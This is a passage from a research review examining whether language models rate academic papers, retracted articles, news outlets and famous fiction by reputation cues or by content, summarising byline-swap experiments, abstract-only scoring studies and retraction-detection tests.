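The models' reviews caught 12.1 percent of the errors. Instructing them to cross-check the abstract, tables and figures raised this to 22.2 percent. Under the ordinary prompt, neither model noticed any of the reversed trends, such as a claim that accuracy falls with depth when the tables show it rising. When the models received only the text, half of their reviews described figures they had not been given. The author's identity did not significantly affect how many errors the models caught.

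These models respond little to either the name or the text, so the lack of a reputation effect is not evidence that they read the papers carefully. It would be better evidence if the same models, with the same prompt and scale, had also scored better papers clearly higher. Claude 3.5 Haiku came nearer to this in the economics experiment, where famous names barely changed its ratings but papers from the top journals scored 0.61 points above those from the lowest-ranked group.

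Small differences in a judge's scores can carry information about a paper, so a narrow range of scores does not prove that the judge is ignoring the text. Lu, Luo and Yu (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?*, had GPT-4o referee finance papers presented at conferences in 2024. Its overall scores averaged 81.9 out of 100, with a standard deviation of only 2.4. After adjusting for the authors' standing, a paper that scored one standard deviation higher was 44 percent more likely to appear in one of the top three finance journals within two years. The model's ratings of correctness and exposition had predictive value, while its ratings of originality and significance had none. These results are correlations with editors' decisions rather than the effects of a swap, and the adjustment for standing may be incomplete.

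### Why the results differ

The three main experiments differ in almost every respect that could matter.

| | Pataranutaporn and colleagues | Howell and colleagues | Alharbi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Four, including GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5-VL-72B, Pixtral-Large |
| Papers | 330 published papers in economics | 10 published papers from several sciences | 165 submissions in machine learning |
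| Role in the prompt | Reviewer for a top-five journal | Editor and specialist reviewer | Conference reviewer |
| Strongest cue | Famous economist | Harvard or Stanford | Highly ranked university |
| Weakest cue | Random name or less prominent university | Less prominent university | Invented university |
| Scale | 1 to 6, each step defined | 1 to 100, and a decision to reject or not | 1 to 10 |
| Penalty for the weaker university | 0.12 to 0.26 points (Chulalongkorn against MIT) | 0.6 to 1.0 percent | 0.05 to 0.06 points |

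Howell and colleagues report a prestige penalty and Alharbi reports none, but their estimates are almost the same size. In Alharbi's study, Qwen's drop from 7.44 to 7.38 is 0.8 percent and Pixtral's from 7.13 to 7.08 is 0.7 percent, both within the range that Howell and colleagues found. Howell and colleagues used many more runs, so they could distinguish such a small difference from chance.

The economics experiment found a larger effect. GPT-4o mini rated papers 0.19 points higher when they were attributed to MIT than when they were attributed to Chulalongkorn, almost 4 percent of the scale's range. In Howell and colleagues' experiment, the penalty was at most about 1 percent of the range. Both experiments used GPT-4o mini, so the choice of model cannot explain the gap. One possible reason is that switching from MIT to Chulalongkorn changes the country as well as the prestige, whereas Howell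 and colleagues compared universities within the same state. Another is that Howell and colleagues used ten papers that *PNAS* had already accepted, and they expect affiliation to count for more when a paper is close to rejection.

The strength of the cue probably explains much of the remaining difference. Naming prominent economists as authors produced the largest effects of the three experiments, and neither Howell and colleagues nor Alharbi tested famous names. Alharbi's low-prestige condition was especially weak because the university was invented, so models could not have learned a reputation for it.

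The scale can also hide an effect. A model assigns a probability to each possible score and then prints one of them. Suppose it gives a paper a 90 percent chance of a 7 and a 10 percent chance of an 8, and a better university changes these to 70 and 30 percent. The average score, weighted by probability, rises from 7.1 to 7.3. But Alharbi used settings that favour the most likely answer and discard unlikely ones, so the model would normally print 7 in both cases. Averaging over many papers recovers some of the lost difference, because some papers have two almost equally likely scores, and a small shift can change which one is printed. For machine learning papers, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025), in *Justice in Judgment*, found that the bias towards highly ranked institutions was clearer in the weighted averages than in the printed scores. Alharbi's test might therefore have found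 more by recording the probabilities.

The names of prominent economists raised LLaMA's ratings less than Gemma's. One reason may be that LLaMA already rated papers close to the top of the scale, which left little room for an increase. In a separate run on blinded papers, its average rating was 5.72 out of 6.

Differences between models also remain a possible explanation, as the contrast between Claude and Gemma shows. In *Machines Prefer Humans as Literary Authors*, Rospocher, Salgaro and Rebora (2026) likewise found that patterns of judgement differed between models when they tested authorship bias in literary evaluation. To separate these explanations, a tester would have to change one feature at a time, for example by putting the famous economists' names on Alharbi's papers while keeping the models, prompt and scale the same. The models in all three experiments date from 2024 or early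 2025, so the effects may differ in size in current models.

### Academic status outside reviewing

Academic status can also affect decisions unrelated to the quality of a text. AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026), in *Need or Reputation?*, asked five models to play a professor who receives requests for a paywalled article, an unpublished dataset or the professor's own CV. In a pilot that presented each request on its own, the models approved all of them. Preferences appeared once the researchers allowed the professor to help only one person.

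Most of the models favoured PhD candidates over undergraduates, postdoctoral researchers and tenured professors, so higher status was not generally an advantage. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured tenured professors when asked for the CV. The choices of the two smaller models, Gemma and Llama, also depended on the order of the candidates in the prompt.

AlDahoul and colleagues found a similar split by country. When one requester came from the Global North and the other from the Global South, the three large models tended to choose the requester from the South, particularly if that person came from a low-income country, while the two small models favoured the North. The large models seem to have treated the country as a sign of need. When reviewing a paper, a model may treat the same detail as a sign of quality, so its response to a country or an academic title in one task may not predict its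 response in another.

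## Retracted papers and scores given from the abstract alone

The swapped-byline experiments kept the paper whole and changed what the model was told about its author. A tester can also remove most of the paper and see whether the scores get worse. Mike Thelwall of the University of Sheffield and his co-workers have done this with journal articles in a series of studies since 2024. They have also tested whether models can identify retracted articles, for which a bad reputation should count.

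### How the models score an article

The scoring rules come from the Research Excellence Framework (REF), which grades research at UK universities. Expert assessors judge each article's originality, significance and rigour on a scale from 1* (nationally recognised) to 4* (world-leading). Thelwall (2024), in *Evaluating Research Quality with Large Language Models*, gave ChatGPT the assessors' guidelines, a request to score an article, and the text. The model's answers vary, so he submitted each article 30 times and took the average. Averaging had helped in an earlier trial on the same 51 articles, where the correlation with human scores was 0.20 for single runs and 0.51 for the average of 15.

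These are rank correlations, which equal 1 when two sets of scores put the articles in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. Ranks suit the task because the models' scores bunch together. In *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (Langfeldt, Aksnes and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 2.0 Flash was given 58 articles as PDFs and returned a score of exactly 3 in 95 percent of 1,740 runs.

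Good human scores are hard to find, because the REF deleted its grades for individual articles. Thelwall used 51 of his own papers, which he had graded privately. Langfeldt and colleagues used confidential ratings from Sheffield's Information School, whose staff had written the articles. Larger studies give each article the average REF grade of the department that submitted it. *In Which Fields Can ChatGPT Detect Journal Article Quality?* (2024) reports a correlation between ChatGPT's scores and these averages of −0.12 in clinical medicine, and from 0.08 in philosophy to 0.78 in psychology, psychiatry and neuroscience in the other fields. But a departmental average gives a weak article from a strong department a high grade. Since departments' results are public, a model that guessed the department from the topic could match the average without judging the article.

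### Replacing the full text with the abstract

Thelwall compared three inputs: the title, the title and abstract, and the full text without tables or references. His own grades averaged 2.75.

| Input | GPT-3.5 Turbo: correlation | Average score | GPT-4o: correlation | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title only | 0.43 | 2.49 | not reported | not reported |
| Title and abstract | 0.67 | 2.75 | 0.68 | 2.99 |
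| Full text | 0.63 | 3.03 | 0.68 | 3.16 |

The full text raised the scores but did not bring their order closer to Thelwall's. The small drop for GPT-3.5 Turbo means little because the sample was 51 papers by one author, who also graded them. Langfeldt and colleagues, using other people's ratings, also found higher scores from the full text and no clear gain in agreement, although their sample was too small to rank the inputs.

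The scores probably rise because a model given only an abstract marks the article down for details the abstract leaves out. In Langfeldt and colleagues' study, one ChatGPT report treated the abstract as the complete work and listed the sample size, the participants and the coding of the data as needing more detail, although the article supplied that detail.

The evidence conflicts on whether language models judge papers better from the full text than from the abstract when the papers have not yet passed peer review. In *Evaluating the Predictive Capacity of ChatGPT for Academic Peer Review Outcomes*, Thelwall and Yaghi (2024) found that using the full text instead of the abstract raised the correlation between ChatGPT's scores and reviewers' ratings from 0.38 to 0.46 for submissions to ICLR, the machine learning conference. An earlier experiment by Zhou and colleagues, which Thelwall cites,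 found the reverse for ICLR submissions from 2017, with correlations of 0.28 for abstracts and 0.09 for full texts. The full text might be more useful before publication because referees have not yet made authors tone down claims that the body of the paper fails to support.

Thelwall (2026) reported a much larger comparison in *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?*, which appeared in September 2026. Two open models scored 73,489 articles from 15 health and life science journals, five times from the title and abstract and five times from the full text. With the full text, the average score rose from 2.46 to 2.61 for GPT-OSS-120B and from 2.69 to 2.94 for Gemma 3 27B. These articles had no expert scores, so the finding that the full text does not improve accuracy still rests on the smaller studies.

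The extra text raised some scores more than others. Thelwall took the difference between each article's two scores, split the articles at the median difference, and looked for words that were more common in one half. With Gemma, "patients" appeared in 32 percent of abstracts in the half that did relatively better from the abstract alone, and in 22 percent in the other half. Articles about soil did relatively better from the full text. With GPT-OSS, machine learning papers did relatively better from the abstract and papers on food quality from the full text. A university that changed the input could therefore change which researchers ranked higher, with no evidence that the new ranking was more accurate.

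### What a partial-input test proves

A *partial-input test* gives the model only part of the text, such as the title and abstract, to see whether its judgement depends on the rest. The resulting score cannot depend on a method or table that appears only in the body. If these scores agree with experts as well as full-text scores do, agreement with experts is no evidence that a model has checked the methods or data.

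The higher scores and the changes in favoured topics show that the body has some influence when a model is given it. Two sets of scores can also match the experts equally well and still differ from each other. GPT-4o's two sets both correlated at 0.68 with Thelwall's grades, but at 0.86 with each other. To test whether a model uses the body properly, one has to keep the abstract fixed and damage the body. Alharbi's planted errors, most of which the models missed, come close to this.

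The result also does not show that a score rests on reputation, because an abstract is content. It states the question, the approach and the main finding, and it can sometimes convey a new idea completely. Langfeldt and colleagues call the models' scores guesses rather than evaluations because the models can produce them from the abstract alone. That description is fair for a rigour score, which depends on details that an abstract leaves out, but less fair for an originality score.

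A paper's reputation can still influence a score given from the title and abstract alone. Thelwall warns that ChatGPT might have learned that an article attracted attention online or appeared in an admired journal, and might connect this with the title and abstract. Langfeldt and colleagues think this is unlikely because models seem to retain little about individual articles. But Gloire and Mitra's author-guessing experiment suggests that a model may recognise a research group's usual subject without remembering the article.

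The abstract can also contain reputation cues. In the September study, GPT-OSS gave below-average scores to articles whose titles or abstracts mentioned Romania or Saudi Arabia, and compared with Gemma, it favoured those that mentioned China. The country names may correlate with the kind of study, such as a survey at a single hospital. Changing the country name in otherwise identical abstracts would show whether the name itself affects the score.

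### When the abstract praises itself

A model that sees only the abstract has to rely on the author's account of what the study achieved. *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (Kousha and Thelwall, October 2026) examined 99,245 articles that universities had submitted to the REF in 2021. The researchers extracted 30,303 common three-word phrases from the abstracts and had a small model pick out 810 that might signal a claim of novelty. The two researchers then judged these phrases independently and kept the 282 that both accepted, such as "the first attempt" and "an innovative approach". About 17.5 percent of the abstracts contained at least one.

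ChatGPT gave those abstracts higher overall scores in all four of the REF's broad subject groups, by 0.08 to 0.11 points on the four-point scale. The difference was mostly in originality. In health and life sciences, abstracts with a novelty phrase scored 0.116 points higher for originality, 0.023 higher for significance and 0.002 higher for rigour. This differs from the halo effect in Huber and colleagues' experiment, where the laureate's name improved referees' answers to every question about the manuscript.

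The study cannot show that the phrases raised the scores, since authors with something new have more reason to call it new. Longer abstracts also have more room for such phrases, and ChatGPT may favour longer abstracts for other reasons. *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* (Kousha and Thelwall, 2026) found that length and linguistic complexity were more strongly associated with ChatGPT's scores than with the REF's in many fields. Abstracts with novelty phrases also ranked higher with ChatGPT than with the REF in 33 of 34 fields, but the REF figure was again a departmental average.

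Experiments provide better evidence that wording matters. Kousha and Thelwall describe one by Li and colleagues in which language models rewrote 120 conference submissions to make their claims of novelty bolder or more cautious. Five AI reviewers generally gave the bolder versions higher scores and the cautious ones lower scores, although the effects varied between models. In another experiment, Kaneko paraphrased only the abstracts of 640 manuscripts, aiming to preserve their meaning. Three models given the full papers rated them higher with the paraphrased abstracts than with the originals, so an abstract's wording can sway a score even when the model also has the body.

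An author's self-praise is part of a paper's content, not its reputation, because it does not come from other people. Hiding the author's name therefore leaves it in place, and a label swap cannot detect its effect. But self-praise isn't evidence of quality, because an author can write "a novel approach" whatever the paper contains, and the phrase gives the model no way to check the claim. The phrase may correlate with real originality while most authors use it honestly, but that correlation would weaken once authors learned that it raised their scores. *In which fields can ChatGPT detect journal article quality?* warns that authors could start writing abstracts to impress ChatGPT rather than to inform readers.

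### Whether a retraction reaches the score

A journal retracts an article by formally withdrawing it after publication, for example because of fraud, serious error, plagiarism or a breach of research ethics. A retraction is part of the article's reputation, but a judge often ought to use it, because fabricated data may look sound in an abstract and the retraction notice may be the only sign of a problem.

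Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025), in *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, chose 217 articles that had attracted a lot of attention in the news, on Wikipedia and on social media. Journals had retracted most of them, and the rest had corrections, formal expressions of concern or public criticism. The team removed retraction labels from the titles and had ChatGPT 4o-mini assess each title and abstract 30 times under the REF guidelines.

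None of ChatGPT's 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or the relevant errors, and 190 of the articles received relatively high scores. In its reports on the 27 lowest-scoring articles, ChatGPT never described the article itself as controversial, though in five cases it described the topic that way, including hydroxychloroquine as a treatment for COVID-19. In a follow-up, the team took 61 claims from retracted articles and asked ChatGPT ten times whether each was true. It said yes or gave another positive answer about two-thirds of the time.

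Because the quality prompt did not ask about retractions, the model might have had information about them that it did not use. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (April 2026), Thelwall therefore asked three models about retractions directly. The test used the 161 articles in the earlier sample that journals had retracted before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' training data ended. The models ran offline and could not look anything up. GPT-OSS-120B identified 29 of the retracted articles (18 percent), Gemma 3 27B 25 (16 percent) and DeepSeek R1 19 (12 percent).

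All three models correctly identified the same 14 articles, where chance would predict fewer than one, so they had probably learned something from similar training text. But their explanations were usually partly or completely wrong. For example, Gemma's explanation for the retraction of a famous superconductivity paper was reproducibility and data fabrication, whereas the official notice cited misreported materials, measurements and data processing. Gemma may have retained the fact that the paper was in trouble but not the reasons.

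The prompt may have lowered the hit rates by instructing the models to answer "from its title and abstract". The models often explained a "no" by pointing to the lack of any sign of a retraction in the text, which is a reasonable way to follow that instruction. Prompting them to recall anything about the article might have produced more hits.

The models rarely missed a retraction notice that was in the text. Thelwall also tested 34,070 articles from eight journals, believing that none had been retracted, but three had titles that began with "RETRACTED:". Given the full text, the models identified the retraction in eight of nine cases. In the ninth, DeepSeek's output wrongly stated that neither the title nor the abstract indicated a retraction.

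The models wrongly labelled an article as retracted only 55 times from the full text and 28 times from the title and abstract, against almost 49,000 correct "not retracted" answers for each input. However, nearly half of the full-text answers were missing or in the wrong format. Some false claims came with elaborate evidence. For one article from *Fractal and Fractional*, a model invented a notice from a different journal, with volume and page numbers, a list of plagiarised papers and an account of mathematical errors.

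The models did not seem to be reacting to real mistakes. When Thelwall asked whether articles contained "clear errors" in their methods, each model's answer was yes for at least 58 percent of the articles with usable answers, whatever the journal, and Gemma's was yes for almost all. A model that finds errors in so many articles cannot identify from their content which ones a journal should retract.

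### A bad reputation attached to the wrong papers

Chatbots can also wrongly flag valid papers as retracted. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes how Metze and colleagues tested 21 chatbots on a list of 132 references. The list included 50 retracted papers by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher with an exceptional number of retractions, and 50 of his valid papers. The other 32 were by different researchers named J. Boldt. On average, the chatbots identified fewer than half of the retracted papers. They also wrongly flagged almost 18 percent of Joachim Boldt's valid papers, compared with about 4.5 percent of the other researchers' papers.

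The chatbots' scores seem to reflect the author's record, but not which of his papers were retracted. Suspicion is a sensible starting point for an author with this record, but retractions are public, and a search would show whether a journal has retracted a particular paper. The comparison with other authors' papers is also imperfect, because those papers may differ in subject and fame too.

The retraction studies and the swapped-university experiments point to opposite failures. In Howell and colleagues' experiment, a university's name shifted the score, whereas in the retraction studies a fact that might have discredited the article usually had no visible effect. One possible reason is that a famous university appears throughout the training text with consistent associations, while a retraction concerns a single article, and much of the writing about a celebrated article predates its retraction.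 Thelwall's results do not establish the cause.

Web access may help, but a chatbot still has to check whether a paper has been retracted and tell the user. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, Gu and colleagues asked ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, questions based on 21 retracted medical imaging papers. Its answers referred to retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in only three.

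*Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes a way to score such behaviour:

Retraction-aware score = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning ÷ all papers cited as support)

A system that cites broadly may score about 0.998 without checking anything, because retracted papers are rare. Testing only on retracted papers is more informative. The same paper cites a study by Yao and colleagues in which ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Grok used 84 of 93 retracted stem-cell articles in their answers.

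A model may recognise a retraction without taking it into account. A tester could have the model score each article with and without "RETRACTED: data fabricated" in its title, then repeat the test with "RETRACTED: duplicate publication". A sound judge should lower its rigour score sharply for fabricated data and hardly at all for duplicate publication.

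## News outlets: rating the brand or the article

A retraction notice concerns a single article. With news, users often ask about the publisher instead, which makes its reputation part of the question.

### Six models rate 2,286 news sites

Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, had six models label 2,286 English-language news sites "reliable" or "unreliable". The models were Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and Llama 4 Maverick, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3. The researchers compared the labels with those of NewsGuard, a company whose staff rate news sites on matters such as accuracy, corrections and disclosure of ownership. NewsGuard rated 1,188 sites reliable and 1,098 unreliable. Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), a similar service, had also rated the credibility of 916 of the sites as low, medium or high.

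Each model received the text of the site's homepage, mostly headlines and descriptions, after software had removed scripts, styling and navigation menus. The prompt, quoted in an earlier version of the study, *Decoding AI Judgment* (2025), told the model to judge "solely on the contents of the webpage". It did not define "reliable". The model also had to state the site's political orientation and list keywords that justified its rating.

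The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85 to 97 percent of the unreliable sites. They did worse on the reliable ones, where GPT-4o mini wrongly labelled 32 percent unreliable and Llama 4 Maverick 35 percent. They often agreed with MBFC on more than 90 percent of the low- or high-credibility sites, but the same two models labelled about three-quarters of the medium-credibility sites unreliable.

Among sites that NewsGuard considered reliable, all six models also mislabelled right-leaning ones more often than centrist or left-leaning ones. Loru and colleagues suggest that extremist rhetoric and misinformation often occur together in training text, so a model may confuse legitimate right-leaning journalism with conspiracy sites that use similar language. They don't take the errors as a sign of partisan preference.

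The keywords fit this explanation. When the models picked out the homepage words behind an "unreliable" rating, they often chose "trump", "biden" and "deep state". For a "reliable" rating, they often chose "local news". Keywords that only summarised the page were similar for sites rated reliable and unreliable, so the models seemed to be responding to how a site covered its topics more than to the topics themselves.

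Loru and colleagues conclude that the models may imitate evaluation without performing it, relying on word associations where a person would reason about evidence. They call the result *epistemia*, an illusion of knowledge that arises when plausible language replaces verification. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) extend this to language models in general in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that a model produces true and false sentences in the same way, by sampling likely words, so a fluent verdict is not evidence that the model evaluated anything.

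### Could a judge that reads the page do the same?

Most of these results could also come from a judge that reads the homepage carefully. A page that promotes natural cures and warns of the deep state gives any reader good reason to distrust it, and a careful reader would also find the medium sites hardest to classify. Careful reading could also explain the errors on reliable sites, because a homepage may show little about ownership or corrections, and the cleaning removed the menus where sites often link to such information.

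The political pattern is harder to interpret. It could arise because reliable right-leaning sites use more heated language and the judge marks that down, or because the judge has learned to associate right-leaning outlets with low reliability. The pattern also counts as error only if NewsGuard's ratings are right. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026), a study of how models that handle both images and text rate news brands, treats agreement with MBFC as alignment with one contested standard, and the same caution applies to agreement with NewsGuard.

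The keywords don't show whether the model judged the article or the outlet. The prompt listed the rating before the keywords, so the model may have chosen keywords to justify a rating it had already given.

The best evidence that the models judge by reputation comes from a test in which they saw only the site's web address. Loru and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine the share of sites given a label that actually deserve it with the share of deserving sites that get the label. A perfect score is 1.

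| Model | Web address only | Homepage text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.77 | 0.79 |

Including the homepage raised Gemini's score by 0.08 and GPT-4o mini's by only 0.02. If the F1 score covers a single label, a judge that gave every site that label would already score 0.65 or 0.68, depending on the label, which makes the models' scores less impressive.

This is a partial-input test, like scoring a paper from its abstract. It shows that a model can get most of its agreement with NewsGuard without reading the page, but not that it ignores the page when it has one. The web address may also contain revealing words, which would help a model rate an outlet that wasn't in its training data. Comparing famous and obscure outlets would help separate recall from reading, since a model can only recall reputations that appeared in its training data. *LLMs left,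 right, and center* (2024) made a similar comparison for GPT-4's labels of political bias, also from the web address alone. A more direct test would be a label swap, which puts one site's name on another's homepage to see whether the rating follows the name or the page.

### Gemini against 50 people

Loru and colleagues also compared a model with 50 people who had no training in fact-checking and followed the same steps. They divided the model's task among *agents*, copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash that each had their own instructions and, in some cases, tools. One agent chose five of six criteria and ranked them. Two others fetched the homepage and up to two articles. Five more each rated the site on one criterion, and a final agent gave the verdict. The people rated Italian news sites, 27 of which the agents could also rate.

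Both groups put factual accuracy first. Gemini consistently ranked transparency about ownership in its top three, while people often ranked it last and gave more weight to manipulative language and professional writing. The agents flagged every site that NewsGuard considered unreliable, but they also flagged 77 percent of the sites that people had rated reliable. Catching every unreliable site is therefore weak evidence of good judgement, since a judge that distrusted nearly every site would do the same. The people's verdicts had no meaningful relation to NewsGuard's.

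This is weak support for the claim about form and substance. Loru and colleagues attribute the people's choice of factual accuracy to deliberate reasoning and the model's identical choice to learned word patterns, but they observed neither process in the experiment. *The illusion of judgement in Large Language Models*, Sapienza University of Rome's summary of the research, drops the paper's "may" and states that models rely on verbal signals associated with reputation or ideology.

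The models also had little opportunity to verify anything. In the main test they had no tools, and in the comparison with people the agents read only the site's own pages. An earlier agent test on 71 sites allowed web searches, but its prompt prohibited looking up human ratings or opinions of the outlet. Gemini used search for 23 percent of the sites and GPT for 20 percent.

Professional fact-checkers often practise *lateral reading*, which means leaving a site to look up its reputation in other sources. Relying on reputation can therefore be consistent with expert judgement, but the judge's information about the outlet should be current, and others should be able to check where it came from.

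### The same story from two outlets

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve small and medium-sized models from six developers with label swaps on news articles. The study covered 60 news outlets, 20 each from the political left, right and centre, along with research journals, conferences and online shops.

ChatGPT wrote 25 pairs of short news articles, each pair covering the same event in different words. Khan and colleagues attached an outlet's name to each article and had the model, in the role of a news editor, choose the one it would publish on the basis of journalistic standards. They balanced the order of the articles and compared every outlet with every other. Each outlet then has a preference percentage:

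Preference for outlet s = comparisons that s won ÷ comparisons that included s

If the name made no difference, every outlet would score about 50 percent. The standard deviation of these percentages measures how much a model's preferences vary between outlets. With 60 outlets, a model that always followed a fixed ranking would have a standard deviation of about 29 percentage points. In a separate test, the researchers asked the models directly which of two outlets had higher standards.

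| Model | News: direct question | News: choosing an article | Journals and conferences: choosing a paper | Shops: choosing a product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 29.2 | 19.6 | 14.7 | 20.2 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 29.0 | 18.1 | 13.7 | 18.3 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 28.8 | 10.3 | 7.8 | 6.1 |
| Ministral-8B | 28.5 | 16.9 | 6.4 | 0.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.4 | 19.0 | 6.9 | 1.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 6.7 | 10.7 | 5.8 | 0.0 |
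| DeepSeek-Llama | 21.3 | 4.1 | 10.8 | 0.0 |

When asked directly, most of the models ranked the outlets with almost no contradictions. Their preferences were usually weaker when they chose between articles, and the ranking implied by those choices did not always match the direct one. A model's answer about which outlets it trusts is therefore a poor guide to how it will treat their articles.

Khan and colleagues conclude that larger models have stronger preferences. This holds for the two Llama models in the table, but Mistral-Nemo is larger than Ministral-8B and had weaker preferences among news outlets. Later training also matters. DeepSeek-Llama, which is Llama-3.1-8B trained further on the output of DeepSeek-R1, had a spread of 4.1 points for news articles, compared with 19.0 for Llama-3.1-8B.

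A model can have a low spread without judging the content. Because the order was balanced, a model that always picked the first option would choose every source exactly 50 percent of the time. This may explain the spreads of zero for shops, where both options had the same product description.

The models generally had stronger preferences among news outlets than among shops or research venues, although Phi-4's and GPT-4.1 Mini's preferences among shops were just as strong. Some preferences varied sensibly with the topic. The models chose a paper labelled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96 percent of the time when the subject was medicine, but 19 percent of the time when it was computer vision. Topic made less difference to the choice of news outlet, perhaps because most outlets cover many subjects.

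The models usually ranked outlets similarly whether they saw a name, a web address or a social media account, but the rankings sometimes changed when the account name looked different from the outlet's name. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80 percent of comparisons under its name, but in only 53 percent under its X handle, @apfactcheck. Using the outlet's web address did not cause a similar drop. Khan and colleagues warn that someone could exploit these associations by imitating a trusted outlet's name.

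These choices still don't measure how much the outlet's name matters relative to the text, because a tiny preference can settle a close comparison, as in Haverals and Martin's side-by-side test. A tester could measure the strength of the preference by making the favoured outlet's article worse, for example by removing its sources one at a time, until the model chose the other article.

### Real articles and an instruction to ignore the source

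Khan and colleagues came closer to this with real articles from AllSides, a website that presents left, centre and right coverage of the same event. For each of 3,855 events, a model chose one of three articles. The researchers hid the outlets' names, showed them, or swapped them between articles.

Showing the outlets' names changed the models' choices substantially, and swapping the names changed them again. Most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, and were more likely to choose a right-leaning article when it carried one of those outlets' names. Part of the apparent preference for left-leaning views is therefore a preference for particular publishers. Several of the smaller models chose fairly evenly.

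The preference for left-leaning outlets may not be purely political. The left-leaning list includes the Associated Press and the right-leaning one includes Breitbart News and *The Epoch Times*, so the two groups may differ in accuracy as well as politics. Matching outlets on accuracy before comparing them would help separate the effect of politics from that of accuracy.

The researchers also told the models not to be swayed by preconceived notions about news sources and to focus solely on the quality of the article. This made little difference, and in some cases the preference for left-leaning and centrist outlets grew. Evidently, the models had not just misread the task as a request to consider the source. For these models, hiding the outlet's name works more reliably than asking them to disregard it.

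Instructions worked better when they specified what to look for. In a separate test with Amazon sellers, GPT-4.1 Nano chose the cheapest offer 48 percent of the time by default and 70 percent of the time when the prompt emphasised price. The model can see and compare prices, but an instruction to ignore an outlet's reputation gives it no figure to compare and leaves the outlet's name in the prompt.

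### When to trust the outlet

Khan and colleagues take no position on whether these preferences are desirable. Whether they are depends on what the reader can check. Suppose 95 percent of one newspaper's exclusive reports turn out to be true, and 60 percent of another's. Both publish the same story, attributed to an unnamed official. A reader with no other evidence should believe the first report with 95 percent confidence and the second with 60 percent, even if the wording is identical.

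Now suppose the reader finds a public document that is 99 times as likely to exist if the story is true as if it is false. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by 99. The odds that the story is true rise from 19:1 to 1,881:1 (99.9 percent) for the first newspaper and from 1.5:1 to 148.5:1 (99.3 percent) for the second. The document shrinks the gap due to the newspapers' records from 35 percentage points to less than one.

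The short articles in Khan and colleagues' first experiment resemble the unverified case. One possible topic was a concert that ended early because of rain, which a model without a search tool cannot verify. Choosing the more dependable outlet is reasonable if the user wants the report most likely to be accurate, but not if the user wants the better-written article.

Even in the first case, the judge needs an outlet's actual record, and its reputation may be a poor substitute. Khan and colleagues searched ten collections of training text for documents that mention both an outlet and the phrase "journalistic standards". The counts did not predict the models' rankings. Fox News, for example, appeared often but ranked low. Because a count cannot distinguish praise from criticism, it remains unclear where the preferences came from. The judge also needs to know that the outlet published the article,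 since a forged report under a trusted name in the prompt would benefit from the same preference.

An opinion column that argues entirely from public facts is closer to Heesen's example of a mathematical proof, because the reader can check from the page whether the conclusion follows, whatever the outlet's record. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) compared people and language models on a similar task, identifying fallacies in arguments, and found that source cues biased the people more. Haverals and Martin found the reverse for literary style. The results may differ because a fallacy is something definite that a model can find.

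The outlet's record can still matter when a reader is judging whether the column's conclusion is true. A column about the cost of a new tram line may argue validly from accurate premises but leave out the expected income from fares. The reader cannot see that omission, so an outlet that often leaves out inconvenient facts deserves more suspicion. A second newspaper's account of the same plan would be better evidence than the outlet's record.

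## Famous fiction: when the model knows the author without being told

In the news experiments, a tester could hide an outlet's name because it was separate from the article. Famous fiction is harder to make anonymous because a model can identify a work or its author from the text alone (*recognition*). If the model then draws on the author's reputation, its score can depend on who wrote the text even without a byline.

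### The texts that DeepSeek R1 recognised

Moëll (2026) ran into this problem in *What is Good?*, a study of what a language model treats as good writing. It used 30 texts, five in each of six tiers: openings of celebrated novels, literary journalism, news reports, blog posts, social media posts and anonymous forum posts. DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, assigned each text to a tier and scored it out of 10.

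In its reasoning, the model identified six of the 30 texts, all from the top two tiers. Four were the openings of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, Gabriel García Márquez's *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, Kazuo Ishiguro's *Never Let Me Go* and Virginia Woolf's *Mrs Dalloway*. The other two were George Orwell's essay "Shooting an Elephant" and Gay Talese's profile of Frank Sinatra.

| Tier | Recognised texts | Average score | Other texts | Average score |
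|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novels | 4 | 9.5 | 1 | 8.0 |
| Literary journalism | 2 | 8.5 | 3 | 8.0 |

The 1.5-point gap among the novels depends on a single text, the opening of James Baldwin's *Giovanni's Room*, and repeating the test cannot fix this. The scores of four of the five novels did not vary over five replications, so the model was consistent, but it may simply have judged Baldwin's opening to be worse than the other four.

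The count of six is also a minimum, because a model can recognise a text without naming its author. One of the blog posts was by Paul Graham, a widely read essayist on technology, and the model did not name him either. It is unclear whether it failed to recognise him or had no reason to mention him.

Moëll also reports that the model sorted recognised texts less accurately, putting four of the six (67 percent) in the right tier, compared with 20 of the other 24 (83 percent). This was apparently because a famous name led it to place journalism in the literary tier. But the comparison counts Joan Didion's essay as recognised, while the paper's own list of recognised texts includes Talese's profile instead. Swapping the two removes the gap, with five of six recognised texts (83 percent) and 19 of the other 24 (79 percent) in the right tier.

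### Imitations and damaged originals

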